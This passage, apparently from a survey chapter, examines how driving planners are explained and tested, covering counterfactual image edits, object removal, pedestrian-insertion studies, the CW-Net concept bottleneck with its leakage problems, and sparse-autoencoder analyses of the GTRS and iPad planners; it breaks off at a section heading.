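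They also found that green or red gleams on building facades could flip the decision to "move forward" or "stop". This is a weakness, but it doesn't mean that the classifier's decision on the original image depended on the facades, which may have had no gleams. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that is enough to alter the decision. A busy street may offer many such changes, and a search that almost always succeeds will find one in many of the places an engineer chooses to look.

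### OCTET: moving things as well

The distance to the car in front matters for braking, but STEEX cannot test it because it keeps the layout fixed. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, another method from Valeo, therefore used a generator that builds each scene from 40 "blobs", which roughly correspond to objects. Five numbers give a blob's position, size, shape and angle, and a separate list of numbers gives its appearance. If its size falls to zero or below, the object disappears. With φₖ for the layout numbers of blob k, ψₖ for its appearance and a superscript 0 for the original image, the distance is

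distance = Σₖ (‖φₖ − φₖ⁰‖₁ + ‖ψₖ − ψₖ⁰‖₁)

The subscript 1 means adding up absolute differences. STEEX adds up squared differences instead, which favors many small changes. The squared sum is 16 for moving one car by four units, but 4 for moving four cars by one unit each. With absolute differences both sums are 4, so the search can change one object and leave the rest alone, which makes the explanation easier to read.

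OCTET found that a driving classifier's decisions depended on both the distance to the car in front and its brake lights. In one scene, the classifier did not output "stop" although the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on. Moving that car closer and making its lights clearer changed the decision. Adding another vehicle with its brake lights on also changed it, which Zemni and colleagues had not expected. They suggest investigating the classifier further.

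They also tested whether counterfactual images help people understand a model. They trained a classifier to decide whether the car could turn right, and deliberately flawed it so that cars on the left could also affect its decision. Forty people studied example images with the classifier's decisions, and half of them also saw counterfactual images. All of them then predicted its decisions on new images without help. The counterfactual group was right 70 percent of the time and the other group 52.5 percent (p = 0.0028). When asked to describe the classifier, 65 percent of the counterfactual group mentioned the left side, and nobody in the other group did.

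This is good evidence that the images carry useful information, although the study was small. The control group saw no explanations, so the study doesn't show whether counterfactuals work better than heat maps. It also used a single classifier with a planted flaw, and a third of the people who saw explanations still missed the flaw.

The Valeo group later tried to automate the search for the pattern. In GIFT, the method Zablocki presents, one model describes the differences between many original images and their counterfactuals, and a language model proposes general rules. For the flawed classifier, the proposals included traffic in the left lane, but also wet roads and a bright dashboard. An image editor then adds or removes each candidate to measure its effect on the decisions. Traffic in the left lane had an effect of 47 percent, where 100 would mean that it fully determined the decision.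 Zablocki reports a 100 percent detection rate for the planted flaw with these explanations.

### Removing one road user at a time

A simpler approach is to remove each road user in turn and run the model again. Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, call this risk object identification. They define a risky object as one that influences the driver's behavior, whether or not a collision is likely. Their network takes about one second of video as input and outputs scores for "go" and "stop". When it predicts "stop", they mask the vehicles and pedestrians one at a time, in every frame, delete the masked object's features from the network and record the new "go" score. They identify the object whose removal raises that score the most as the cause.

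They compared the chosen objects with human labels of what had made the driver stop or swerve. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over ten thresholds for how closely the boxes had to match. The middle column shows results for their adaptation of Kim and Canny's method, which masks only objects that receive enough attention.

| Reason for stopping or swerving | Random choice | Attention, then masking | Object removal |
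|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing vehicle | 15.1 | 41.9 | 43.0 |
| Crossing pedestrian | 7.1 | 21.5 | 27.0 |
| Parked vehicle | 6.4 | 34.6 | 39.8 |
| Congestion | 5.5 | 62.7 | 81.0 |

These percentages measure agreement with the human driver's reason, not faithfulness. A wrong choice could mean that the removal test failed or that it correctly exposed causal confusion.

Removing single objects also misses causes that work together. Suppose a car approaches the crossing at 6 meters per second. The woman is on the crossing, a car is braking in the next lane and a van is parked at the curb. These are the planner's speeds for two seconds later, all invented for illustration:

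| Removed from the scene | Planned speed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 m/s | – |
| Woman | 1.2 m/s | +0.2 |
| Braking car | 1.3 m/s | +0.3 |
| Parked van | 2.0 m/s | +1.0 |
| Woman and braking car | 5.0 m/s | +4.0 |

When objects are removed one at a time, the van ranks first and the woman last. But the planner slows down mainly because of the woman or the braking car, and since either is enough, their effect shows only when both are removed. Testing every pair takes many more runs, since 20 objects form 190 pairs, and testing every possible group would take more than a million.

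Li and colleagues ran into this problem with real traffic. A driver who has stopped behind another car at a red light would still have to stop if that car were gone. In another scene, several pedestrians were crossing together. Removing any one of them should have left the decision at "stop", but the network gave high "go" scores each time. The team suspected that their masking had also weakened the features of the people nearby. When they painted each person out of the image instead, the "go" scores fell, which supports that suspicion.

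*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes the scene inside the planner instead of editing pixels. It studies SparseDrive, an end-to-end planner that represents each detected object by its own internal vector, and replaces one vector at a time with a neutral one. On average, replacing the vector of an object that could physically affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as much as replacing that of an object that could not. In some frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object moved the plan as much as a relevant one.

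Removing an object from the scene shows whether it influenced the decision, but not whether that influence was justified. Guo and colleagues therefore judged each object's relevance separately, using the time to a possible collision, its overlap with the car's path and its type. But this rule would give a low score to a van parked beside the lane, although a careful driver might slow down because a child could step out from behind it.

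### Erasing and adding pedestrians

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used image editing to test six released planners, including three driving VLAs. In 246 recorded scenes from Singapore, they erased a pedestrian near the car's path and, as a control, darkened the original image to look like night. Erasing the pedestrian changed the plan more than darkening did in only 4 to 23 percent of scenes. In a separate set of scenes, three of the six planners planned to drive faster in the dark, one of them by 37 percent.

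Most of the recorded cars were standing still, so Yang and colleagues also ran the planners with the car's speed set to 4 or 8 meters per second. Across the recorded and substituted speeds, they found 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian came within a meter of the pedestrian's actual path. They counted a response as avoidance if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a meter on average and added at least half a meter of clearance. Only 15 cases, or 1.9 percent, qualified. The substituted speeds did not match the images, which may have impaired the planners. The rate was the same at the recorded speeds, but that was one case out of 53.

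Editing artifacts are unlikely to explain the result. When the team pasted the same kind of filling onto empty road, it had only 5 to 17 percent of the effect of removing a pedestrian. A separate detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5 percent of the edited images, so a few removals were incomplete.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) added objects instead. They placed a computer-drawn pedestrian or stationary car on the path the recorded car went on to drive, half a second to two seconds ahead. The object appeared consistently in every camera view and earlier frame the model received, and only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed. They tested four driving VLAs and two models built on video generators. The best result came from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, where 62 percent of its plans still led to a collision.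 Excluding scenes where hard braking could not have prevented the collision barely changed how much seeing the object helped.

Two findings count against the explanation that the models ignored the objects because they looked artificial. An ordinary detector found 99.3 percent of the objects in the front camera. When Theodoridis and colleagues used edited scenes to retrain only the part of one VLA that produces its trajectory, the model braked much more often, including for hazards in unedited recordings. The rest of the model was evidently already passing on enough information about the hazard. Both studies were open-loop, but putting a person in the car's path was not enough to make most of these planners switch from a plan that would hit the person to a safe one.

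Researchers also remove objects to test a model's written reasons, and edit images to test its internal features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* does the latter, using a diffusion editor to change one thing in the front camera image.

### Generated and reconstructed scenes

Video generators can change conditions that are hard to edit in a single photograph. *Drive&Gen* (2025) varies the time of day while keeping the traffic the same, which recordings can't do because roads are emptier at night. The planner's trajectories were most accurate at noon and slightly less accurate at midnight. *Composing Driving Worlds through Disentangled Control for Adversarial Scenario Generation* (2026) changes a scene's layout or an object's identity or motion, and each kind of edit made planning substantially worse. These are mainly stress tests, which identify conditions that make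 planning worse but don't search for the smallest change that would alter a particular decision.

For closed-loop tests, researchers can reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions and render what the cameras would see as the car takes a different path. The reconstruction is least reliable where the original cameras captured little. *CriticalScenes* (2026) shows artifacts in such places and uses a second network to reduce them. Theodoridis and colleagues object that reconstruction redraws the whole image, so a comparison with the original recording does not isolate the effect of the added object. Comparing two reconstructions, one with the object and one without, would largely solve this, but it would measure the planner's response to reconstructed images, which may differ from its response to real ones.

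## Planners that must decide through named concepts

Heat maps and edited scenes explain a network after training, so each explanation must be checked against the network. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand directly. An explanation that matched a network in every case would be equivalent to the network and could replace it. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its reader can't tell which ones. Rudin also pointed out that many models usually fit the same data about equally well, so there is a fair chance that people can understand at least one of them.

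The usual objection to such models is that they perform worse, and Zablocki, in an overview for Valeo (2025), warned that driving models explainable by design may lose accuracy. Rudin regards this trade-off as largely a myth, but her best evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age or number of past arrests. A camera pixel has no such meaning by itself, so a driving model first has to compute meaningful quantities from the pixels. It will drive worse if those quantities leave out something the planner needs.

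In at least one case, a more interpretable network drove better. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) added a term to an existing network's training objective so that its feature maps would respond to different parts of the image. Roughly, the term takes the highest value at each location across all the maps and rewards a large total. Two equally active maps that concentrate on the same car give a total of about 1, while two that concentrate on different objects give about 2. Using only one camera, the network had a higher route completion rate and better infraction results than the top entries on the leaderboard of CARLA, a driving simulator. However, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn measured interpretability partly by how well the highlighted regions overlapped with reference regions, which tests plausibility.

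### Outputs beside the plan

Many driving networks produce extra outputs that people can read. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn mention images with every region labeled, depth estimates and the predicted motion of other road users. Developers add these as auxiliary tasks because learning them improves the network's internal vector z. The network then computes two things from the same vector:

map = A(z)

trajectory = P(z)

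An engineer could delete A after training and the car would drive exactly as before. The map may show the woman at the crossing even if P does not use the part of z that represents her. Attention weights are a mixed case because the network uses them to compute its plan, but the plan may not depend on much of the information they pass on.

A cost map is closer to the decision. The network assigns a cost to each location at several future moments, and the planner ranks candidate trajectories by the costs along their paths, so changing the map can change the plan. But a high cost on the crossing, like a bad collision score, doesn't show what in the scene caused it.

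A concept bottleneck adds names. It is a layer of human-named quantities through which the decision must pass:

c = C(z)

trajectory = P(c)

The only input to P is c, a list of values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle". In *Driving Through the Concept Gridlock*, Echterhoff and colleagues used a layer of such concepts to predict control commands from driving scenes, and it performed competitively with ordinary visual features. They wanted to know whether a change in driving, such as in the gap a driver keeps, was caused by something on the road or by a shift in the driver's preferences.

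### The Concept-Wrapper Network

Kenny, Tomov, Shah and others at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional built a concept bottleneck into a planner that could already drive. They call the method the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net. Their paper, *Explainable Deep Learning Improves Human Mental Models of Self-Driving Cars*, appeared in 2024, and *Nature* published a later version in September 2026.

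The original planner encodes the scene, generates candidate trajectories and scores each one. If zₖ is its internal vector for candidate k and R is its last layer, which turns that vector into a score, then

chosen trajectory = the k with the highest R(zₖ)

CW-Net replaces R with two parts, a concept classifier C and a new scoring layer R′:

chosen trajectory = the k with the highest R′(C(zₖ))

The layers before C are frozen, so training changes only the parameters of C and R′. The vectors zₖ are therefore the same as in the original planner.

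Training has two targets. The concept values should match labels, and the resulting choice should match the driving of the original planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the labels came from a dataset of 130 million example scenes, each with several labeled concepts. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the usual objective for concept bottlenecks in a form equivalent to

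total loss = decision loss + β × (sum of the concept losses)

where the number β sets how much weight the labels get. If β is small, the network can make good decisions with concept values that fit their names badly.

The car now uses R′ instead of R, so CW-Net explains the wrapped planner, and its explanations apply to the original planner only where the two agree. MIT News describes the method as leaving the original model unaltered, but this is true only of the frozen layers. CW-Net does not explain those layers. If "approaching stopped vehicle" is high on an empty road, an engineer learns that the mistake arose before R′ but not what in the scene produced it.

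### A stop decided by three numbers

Suppose a wrapped planner at the pedestrian crossing has three concepts and two candidates, stopping or driving on. Let R′ be a weighted sum. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Approaching pedestrian | Close to cyclist | Making progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in R′ | −5 | −3 | +2 | |
| Stop | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.1 |
| Drive on | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −2.5 |

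Stopping wins by 1.4 points. The pedestrian concept gives stopping a 3-point advantage, progress gives driving on a 1.6-point advantage, and the cyclist concept makes no difference because both candidates have the same value for it. To test this explanation, an engineer can lower the pedestrian value for driving on from 0.8 to 0.2. This raises the score for driving on to 0.5, so the car drives on.

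This intervention is much cleaner than erasing the woman from an image, because it leaves no gray hole or smudge, and it requires running only a small layer once. If R′ were a larger network, the engineer could no longer read the contributions off the weights, but could still change the values and compute the new choice.

*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a dashboard that shows which concepts are occurring as the car drives. In the example, a dashboard with only the chosen candidate's values would show 0.2 for "approaching pedestrian", because a car that stops short of her does not approach her much. The car stops because of the difference between that 0.2 and the rejected candidate's 0.8, so a driver would need to see both values.

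### Driving scores and concept scores

Tomov, a research scientist at Motional, says that CW-Net's driving ability differed by less than 1 percent from that of leading planning algorithms in the team's comparison. Two error measures in the 2024 results of Kenny and colleagues show slightly larger differences, but these favor CW-Net, whose errors are 1.1 and 1.3 percent smaller than the original planner's. The usual objection to interpretable design, that it reduces performance, therefore does not hold for this planner.

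It may still hold for better planners. Tomov describes the planner they used as an earlier experimental version that was competitive but had notable gaps, and such a planner may lose less by deciding through concepts. *DriveZero* (2026) reports a score of 95.16 out of 100 on one test set of nuPlan, a common planning benchmark. A planner at that level probably depends on finer distinctions between candidates, which a short list of concepts could miss.

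The concept classifier did much worse than the driving scores might suggest. In the 2024 version, Kenny and colleagues report these averages across concepts:

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | share of all yes-or-no answers that were right |
| Precision | 23% | share of "yes" answers that were right |
| Recall | 77% | share of real occurrences that got a "yes" |
| F1 | 0.31 | combined score for precision and recall, where 1 is perfect |

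If the classifier had exactly the average accuracy, precision and recall on a single concept, that concept would have to be present in about 164 of every 1,000 scenes. The classifier would find 126 of these and miss 38, and it would also report the concept in 423 scenes where it was absent. It would be right in 539 scenes, while a program that always answered "no" would be right in 836. A "yes" from the classifier would raise the chance that the concept was present only from 16 to 23 percent. The classifier may do far better or worse on individual concepts, but in this average case a driver who believed a "yes" would usually be wrong.

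These results are hard to reconcile with MIT News's claim that the large dataset enabled CW-Net to identify concepts accurately in many settings. The classifier may have improved between the two versions. However, The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* mentions that the supplement to the *Nature* version still contains errors in concept classification. The article also cites the project's page, which calls CW-Net a proof of concept tested in limited scenarios and on one type of planner.

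Precision and recall also depend on the threshold for a "yes". If the developers set it low, the classifier will catch most real occurrences but raise many false alarms, which is the pattern here. The scoring layer does not have to apply a threshold, so a value of 0.3 could carry useful information for R′ even if it is a bad basis for a yes-or-no label. The weak scores are therefore stronger evidence against the labels than against the planner.

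### Concept leakage

Oddly, a planner can choose trajectories as well as before when its only input is a set of concepts that its classifier often gets wrong. One possible reason is concept leakage, in which a unit named after a concept also carries other information. Almudévar and colleagues trace this to the training objective, which rewards a unit for containing everything needed to predict its concept but doesn't penalize it for containing anything else. They point out that, in the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input and still meet the requirement.

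A concept's value can carry extra information if it is an ordinary number. Suppose any value above 0.5 means "yes". Then 0.61 and 0.68 both mean that a cyclist is close, and the second decimal digit can encode the speed of the car ahead. If C and R′ train together, the decision loss encourages this encoding whenever the speed helps with scoring.

Leakage is especially likely when the named concepts are too few to determine the decision. Concept completeness compares a bottleneck's accuracy with that of an unrestricted model. In a driving example from PyC Team's *Quantitative metrics in concept interpretability*, a model that decides from concepts such as the color of a traffic light is right 95 percent of the time, and a black-box model 96 percent. The ratio is 0.99, which suggests that the concepts contain nearly everything the task requires. CW-Net's driving scores would also make its concepts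 look almost complete. But a leaky bottleneck would score equally well, so the measure doesn't distinguish a good set of concepts from badly named channels.

There is another reason to suspect leakage in a planner that compares trajectories. The value of "approaching stopped vehicle" can sensibly differ between two candidates, since one may approach the vehicle and the other may not. But "close to cyclist", read as a statement about the present scene, should have the same value for every candidate, because the cyclist is equally close whichever one the planner chooses. If the value differs anyway, the difference must reflect information about the trajectories. If every concept described only the present scene and the classifier were perfect, all the candidates would get the same score and the planner would have no basis for choosing.

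At the crossing, the weights are the same as before and there is no cyclist. But human drivers in the training recordings often slowed down near cyclists, and the unit has learned to respond to passing a car that is braking.

| | Approaching pedestrian | Close to cyclist | Making progress | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.1 |
| Drive on | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 | −2.6 |

The car stops, and the explanation is "close to cyclist". An intervention confirms that the unit with this name caused the stop. If the engineer lowers its value from 0.8 to 0.1, the score for driving on rises to −0.5 and the car drives on. But a passenger who reads the unit's name will look for a cyclist, and an engineer may collect more recordings of cyclists when the fault lies in how the planner treats brake lights and pedestrians.

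Changing a unit's value tests whether the unit affects the planner's decision. Testing whether its name is right requires changing the scene, for instance by adding a cyclist or switching off the brake lights, and measuring how the unit's value changes.

### What the claim of causal faithfulness covers

Kenny told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions" and that this provides certain guarantees. Tomov contrasts CW-Net with natural-language explanations, which are understandable but may be inaccurate. He writes that if the car brakes, the system can name the concept that triggered the braking.

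The claim is correct for the scoring step. R′ receives only the concept values, so it must give two candidates with the same values the same score. This follows from the design, so no experiment is needed to establish it. Heat maps and the sentences a driving VLA writes don't provide this guarantee.

The guarantee does not cover everything the car does. An earlier part of the planner generates the candidates, and if none of them steers around an obstacle, no concept value explains the failure. Other systems can also override the planner. In one road test, the planner chose an unsafe trajectory, and a backup braking system stopped the car for a cyclist. Tomov reports this case himself, and it contradicts his broader statement about braking. The Rundown explains that the experimental planner was not set up to take cyclists as input. If that was also true during training, the "close to cyclist"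 unit must have relied on other features that tend to accompany cyclists, and a high value could never have meant that the planner had registered a cyclist.

Kenny and colleagues also describe a parallel variant, in which the concept classifier runs beside the original scoring layer and has no effect on the plan. They used this variant instead of the bottleneck in a road test involving parked cars. Like an auxiliary map, the classifier's output may show what information the planner's internal vector contains, but not whether the planner uses it.

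A defender of CW-Net can reply that a faithful explanation should sometimes contain a false label. If the planner represents a stopped vehicle on an empty road, "approaching stopped vehicle" correctly describes what the planner represents, which is what the engineer needs to know. Tomov interprets one of the road tests this way, describing the planner as "hallucinating" a vehicle ahead. This is a good argument against judging the labels only by the state of the road. But the same label would appear if the planner represented no vehicle and the classifier had misclassified its internal vector, or if the unit were responding to something else. With precision averaging 23 percent, an engineer can't assume that the planner represented a vehicle. The planner acts on the value in all three cases, so an engineer can't tell from the design alone which one occurred.

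### Possible remedies

The crudest way to stop leakage is to round each concept to yes or no before the scoring layer receives it. Almudévar and colleagues discuss such designs, called hard concept bottlenecks. Rounding both 0.61 and 0.68 to 1 removes the information hidden in the second digit, but also most of what a planner needs to compare similar trajectories. Three yes-or-no concepts allow only eight combinations, and so at most eight different scores. Even with 20 concepts, two candidates that pass a parked van at slightly different distances would usually get the same concept values and therefore the same score. Measuring how much worse CW-Net drives with rounded concepts would be a simple way to check how much it depends on the extra information.

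Almudévar and colleagues propose a softer restriction. Their method adds a second small network that tries to predict each unit's value from the concept label alone, and it penalizes the main network for any mismatch. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty comes down to a squared distance:

penalty = (unit value − target)²

The target is +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. If a cyclist is present, a unit at 3.5 receives a penalty of 0.25. This penalty discourages the unit from taking different values in two scenes with cyclists, so it can encode little about the speed of the car ahead. The method also adds random noise to the units, which hides small differences that remain. However, the method depends on accurate labels. If the label for "close to cyclist" is often wrong, the penalty trains the unit to reproduce those errors.

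Leakage can also make human corrections less effective. In many concept bottlenecks, a person can overwrite a wrong concept value to improve the decision. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that current models don't benefit properly from such corrections when the input is unlike their training data. The corrected concept is right, but the leaked information that comes with it may be wrong for the unfamiliar scene. Their model, MixCEM, learns to use leaked information only when the input is familiar enough for that information to be reliable. It accepts some leakage in exchange for accuracy, so it does more to protect the decision than to preserve the meaning of the concept labels.

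With a longer list of concepts, the units would carry less information that their names don't describe, and MIT News mentions more concepts as a possible extension of CW-Net. But each concept needs labels, and a driver has to read the result while supervising a car. If the original layers stay frozen, a new concept also can't add information that the planner never encoded. Developers could retrain those layers together with the concepts, but that might change how the car drives. Or they could start with the features the planner already has and look for names afterward, which is the approach behind sparse autoencoders.

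## Finding features inside a trained planner with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a planner's internal activity using a few features from a large set. Training it requires no labels and does not change the planner's parameters. Researchers name the features only after extracting them, so a feature may have no clear name or get the wrong one.

An early use in driving was in forecasting networks, which predict where road users will go. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) used sparse autoencoders to refine patterns that, when added to such a network's activity, changed the predicted speed or direction. Two studies from 2026 apply the method to end-to-end planners. Motzkus and Bernhard examined two existing planners in July. In October, *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, by Manav Gagvani and colleagues at Purdue University,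 examined a smaller planner that the team had built.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each layer of a network outputs a list of numbers, and each position in the list is a neuron. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so an engineer usually can't find one neuron just for pedestrians and another just for red lights. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a pattern across many neurons. This works as long as only a few features are present at a time.

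Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three things:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car ahead | 1 | 0 |
| Red light | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 is active both for cars and for pedestrians, so its value alone doesn't tell an engineer which of them the network detected.

### Rewriting activity as a few features

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder E takes the activity vector x and computes a value for every feature. The top-k rule then keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, which gives the list z. The decoder D holds one pattern per feature. It multiplies each pattern by the feature's value and adds up the results:

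z = top-k(E(x))

x̂ = Dz = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Training adjusts E and D so that the reconstruction x̂ comes close to x. Over N recorded vectors, the reconstruction loss is

loss = (1/N) × Σₚ ‖xₚ − x̂ₚ‖²

Some features never make it into the top k, so developers usually add a term that revives these "dead" features.

In the two-neuron layer with k = 1 and activity x = (1.5, 1.6), a simple encoder takes the dot product of x with each pattern. This gives 1.5 for the car, 1.6 for the red light and 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2.18 for the pedestrian. The top-k rule keeps only the pedestrian. The reconstruction is 2.18 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.31, 1.74), with a squared error of only 0.058.

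But a car ahead with value 1.5 and a red light with value 1.6 would produce exactly the same activity. If the street has a car waiting at a red light and no pedestrian, the autoencoder's explanation is wrong even though its reconstruction is almost perfect.

The problem also appears at a larger scale. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each reproduced 71 percent of the variance in this activity, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the top-k kind recovered 43 percent. The researchers also trained autoencoders on a real language model while holding some of the autoencoders' parameters at or near random values. These scored about as well as normal ones on how easily their features could be described (0.87 against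 0.90) and on targeted edits (0.73 against 0.72). Neither driving study makes this comparison, which would serve the same purpose as randomizing a network's weights to test its heat maps.

Features can also change when researchers retrain the autoencoder. In one large case, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that training runs that differed only in their random starting values shared just 30 percent of their features. Top-k autoencoders, the kind that both driving studies use, were more sensitive to the starting values than an older kind. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that do reappear carry most of the useful information, which makes the instability less serious than it might seem. An engineer who finds a suspicious feature should still check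 that it reappears in a second run.

### Giving features names

To name a feature, researchers usually collect the scenes in which it is most active and look for what they have in common. Motzkus, Schlauch and colleagues did this for Wayformer, a forecasting network, in *Can I Trust My Trajectory Prediction Model?* (2025). The scenes that most activated feature 6958 all showed left turns. Raising the feature's value also shifted predictions to the left in randomly chosen scenes, which makes "left turn" a well-supported name. Other features were harder to name, and one seemed to respond to a single recorded scenario.

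Such memorization may be common. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) found that most features in robot-arm models corresponded to memorized stretches of particular training demonstrations. A minority were general, such as a feature for grasping, and these could be used to steer the robot in new tasks. Driving datasets contain many frames from the same drive, so planners' features may also reflect memorized stretches of driving.

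Naming a feature after the scenes that activate it most strongly describes what activates it, but not what it does to the output. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) stress this difference in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, a replication of well-known results on language models. They could steer the model with named features, but the effect depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the change and the context.

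Motzkus and Bernhard therefore combine several sources of evidence. They group features that are active together and compute heat maps for single features. They warn that these maps can mislead, because a feature for weather or lighting has no particular place in the image. Maps for one of their planners also tend to highlight the center because of how the network processes images.

### Linking features to outputs

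Activation patching is an intervention on one feature. Researchers replace its value with its average over the dataset, run the rest of the network and measure how much an output f changes:

effectᵢ = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to its mean)|

This requires a separate run for every feature in every scene. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that uses the gradient:

attributionᵢ = ∂f/∂zᵢ × (zᵢ − mean of zᵢ)

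Like a gradient heat map, it fails where the output is saturated, and can give zero to a feature that matters.

Motzkus and Bernhard use attribution patching to make a shortlist, then apply activation patching only to that list. They keep the links whose effect exceeds a set fraction of the strongest link's effect. The result is a circuit, a small part of the network that accounts for a particular behavior. Attribution patching may leave a feature off the shortlist if its effect is saturated. Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other, as happened at the crossing when only the woman or only the braking car was removed. In robotics, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses both kinds of patching to study how models respond when a command is reworded.

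Researchers can also suppress a feature by setting its value to zero, or amplify it by adding to its value. The decoder turns the edited list z′ back into a vector Dz′, and the planner continues its computation from that vector.

### What inserting an autoencoder costs

Motzkus and Bernhard studied the planners GTRS, which scores thousands of fixed candidate trajectories, and iPad, which repeatedly refines a small set of proposed trajectories. They placed the autoencoder just before the scorer, about where CW-Net has its concepts, so like CW-Net, it does not explain the earlier layers.

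The autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original vector, so the scorer doesn't receive any information the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The table gives the results for GTRS with several top-k versions of the autoencoder. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, compliance with traffic rules and progress.

| Features | Active at once | Variance explained | Driving score |
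|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | – | – | 0.524 |
| 64 | 16 | 96.5% | 0.485 |
| 128 | 32 | 98.1% | 0.418 |
| 256 (chosen) | 64 | 99.5% | 0.497 |
| 1,024 | 64 | 99.0% | 0.510 |
| 1,024 | 128 | 99.2% | 0.552 |

The chosen version leaves only 0.5 percent of the variance unexplained, but inserting it lowers the driving score by about 5 percent. Better reconstruction also does not consistently mean better driving. The version with 128 features reconstructs the activity better than the one with 64 but drives much worse, and the largest version drives better than the original planner. Small losses in reconstruction can apparently change which candidate the planner selects. An explanation drawn from the autoencoder therefore applies strictly to the planner with the autoencoder inserted, and only approximately to the original planner.

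Motzkus and Bernhard chose the version with 256 features because its features best matched the car's speed, acceleration and driving command, and because they feared that a larger one would memorize scenarios. However, the planner receives these three values as inputs, so a match shows that the autoencoder preserves them but is little evidence that it separates pedestrians from brake lights. The autoencoder is also less sparse than its name suggests, since 64 of its 256 features are active for each candidate. That is too many for a passenger to read as an explanation of one stop, and even an engineer would have to pick out the most important ones.

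### Cars ahead, traffic lights and an unused camera

GTRS has separate outputs for different parts of the driving score, such as collisions, progress and traffic-light compliance, so patching can show how much each feature affects each part. Several features that were most active when another car was close ahead influenced all the parts, including traffic-light compliance. As one would hope, they affected the collision scores much more strongly for candidate trajectories likely to hit the car ahead.

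Motzkus and Bernhard illustrate the traffic-light effect with feature 58 and attribute it to a correlation in the training data. A car close ahead often means that traffic is waiting at a light, so the planner may judge compliance with the light partly from the car. This resembles the planner at the crossing that brakes for brake lights. If the planner relies on this shortcut, it may misjudge a red light when no other car is there.

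The patching experiment shows that feature 58 affects the traffic-light score, but not that the feature represents only the car ahead. The top scenes contain cars ahead, and many may also contain traffic lights. If the feature responds partly to the lights, its influence on the score is reasonable and its name is incomplete. Testing an edited image with the same light but no car would help to show whether the feature responds only to the car. If the planner does use the car as a shortcut, the benchmark is unlikely to expose it, because the planner already scores 0.999 out of 1 for traffic-light compliance.

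They also point out that a scene can get a high compliance score because it has no traffic light. In that case, the highest-scoring scenes are useless for learning what the planner responds to, and the lowest-scoring ones are more informative. They suggest that future planners predict violations instead, so that evidence of a violation produces high activity.

Motzkus and Bernhard removed iPad's inputs one at a time and recorded which features changed. Removing the rear camera changed none of them, and they found no measurable gradient from the planner's output back to that camera. This is stronger evidence than the traffic-light finding because it doesn't depend on the name of any feature. The planner had apparently learned to ignore the rear camera, although a driver changing lanes would want to know what is coming from behind. They suggest that developers either leave the camera out or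 train the planner in a way that forces it to use the camera.

### Switching off three features

Feature 177 in GTRS had a negative influence on several parts of the score, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene, without retraining the planner:

| Measure | Features on | Features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
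| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving in the correct direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Keeping enough time to a possible collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Traffic-light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The overall score also exceeds the untouched planner's 0.524, so the gain more than offsets the drop caused by inserting the autoencoder. It is also higher than the overall score of every version in the previous table, so the gain is less likely to be a side effect of reconstruction. The planner drove more safely but made less progress. In the examples that Motzkus and Bernhard show, it replaced risky, fast trajectories with more moderate ones that stayed in the lane.

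The three features clearly affect the plan, but the result is a weak explanation because Motzkus and Bernhard don't say what the features represent. They selected the features by their effects on the scores, and an engineer still wouldn't know which kind of scene to collect more of. They also don't compare the result with switching off three other features, which would show whether the choice of features mattered. Although they refer to improved closed-loop behavior, they describe the benchmark as open-loop.

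### Recovering what the planner was told

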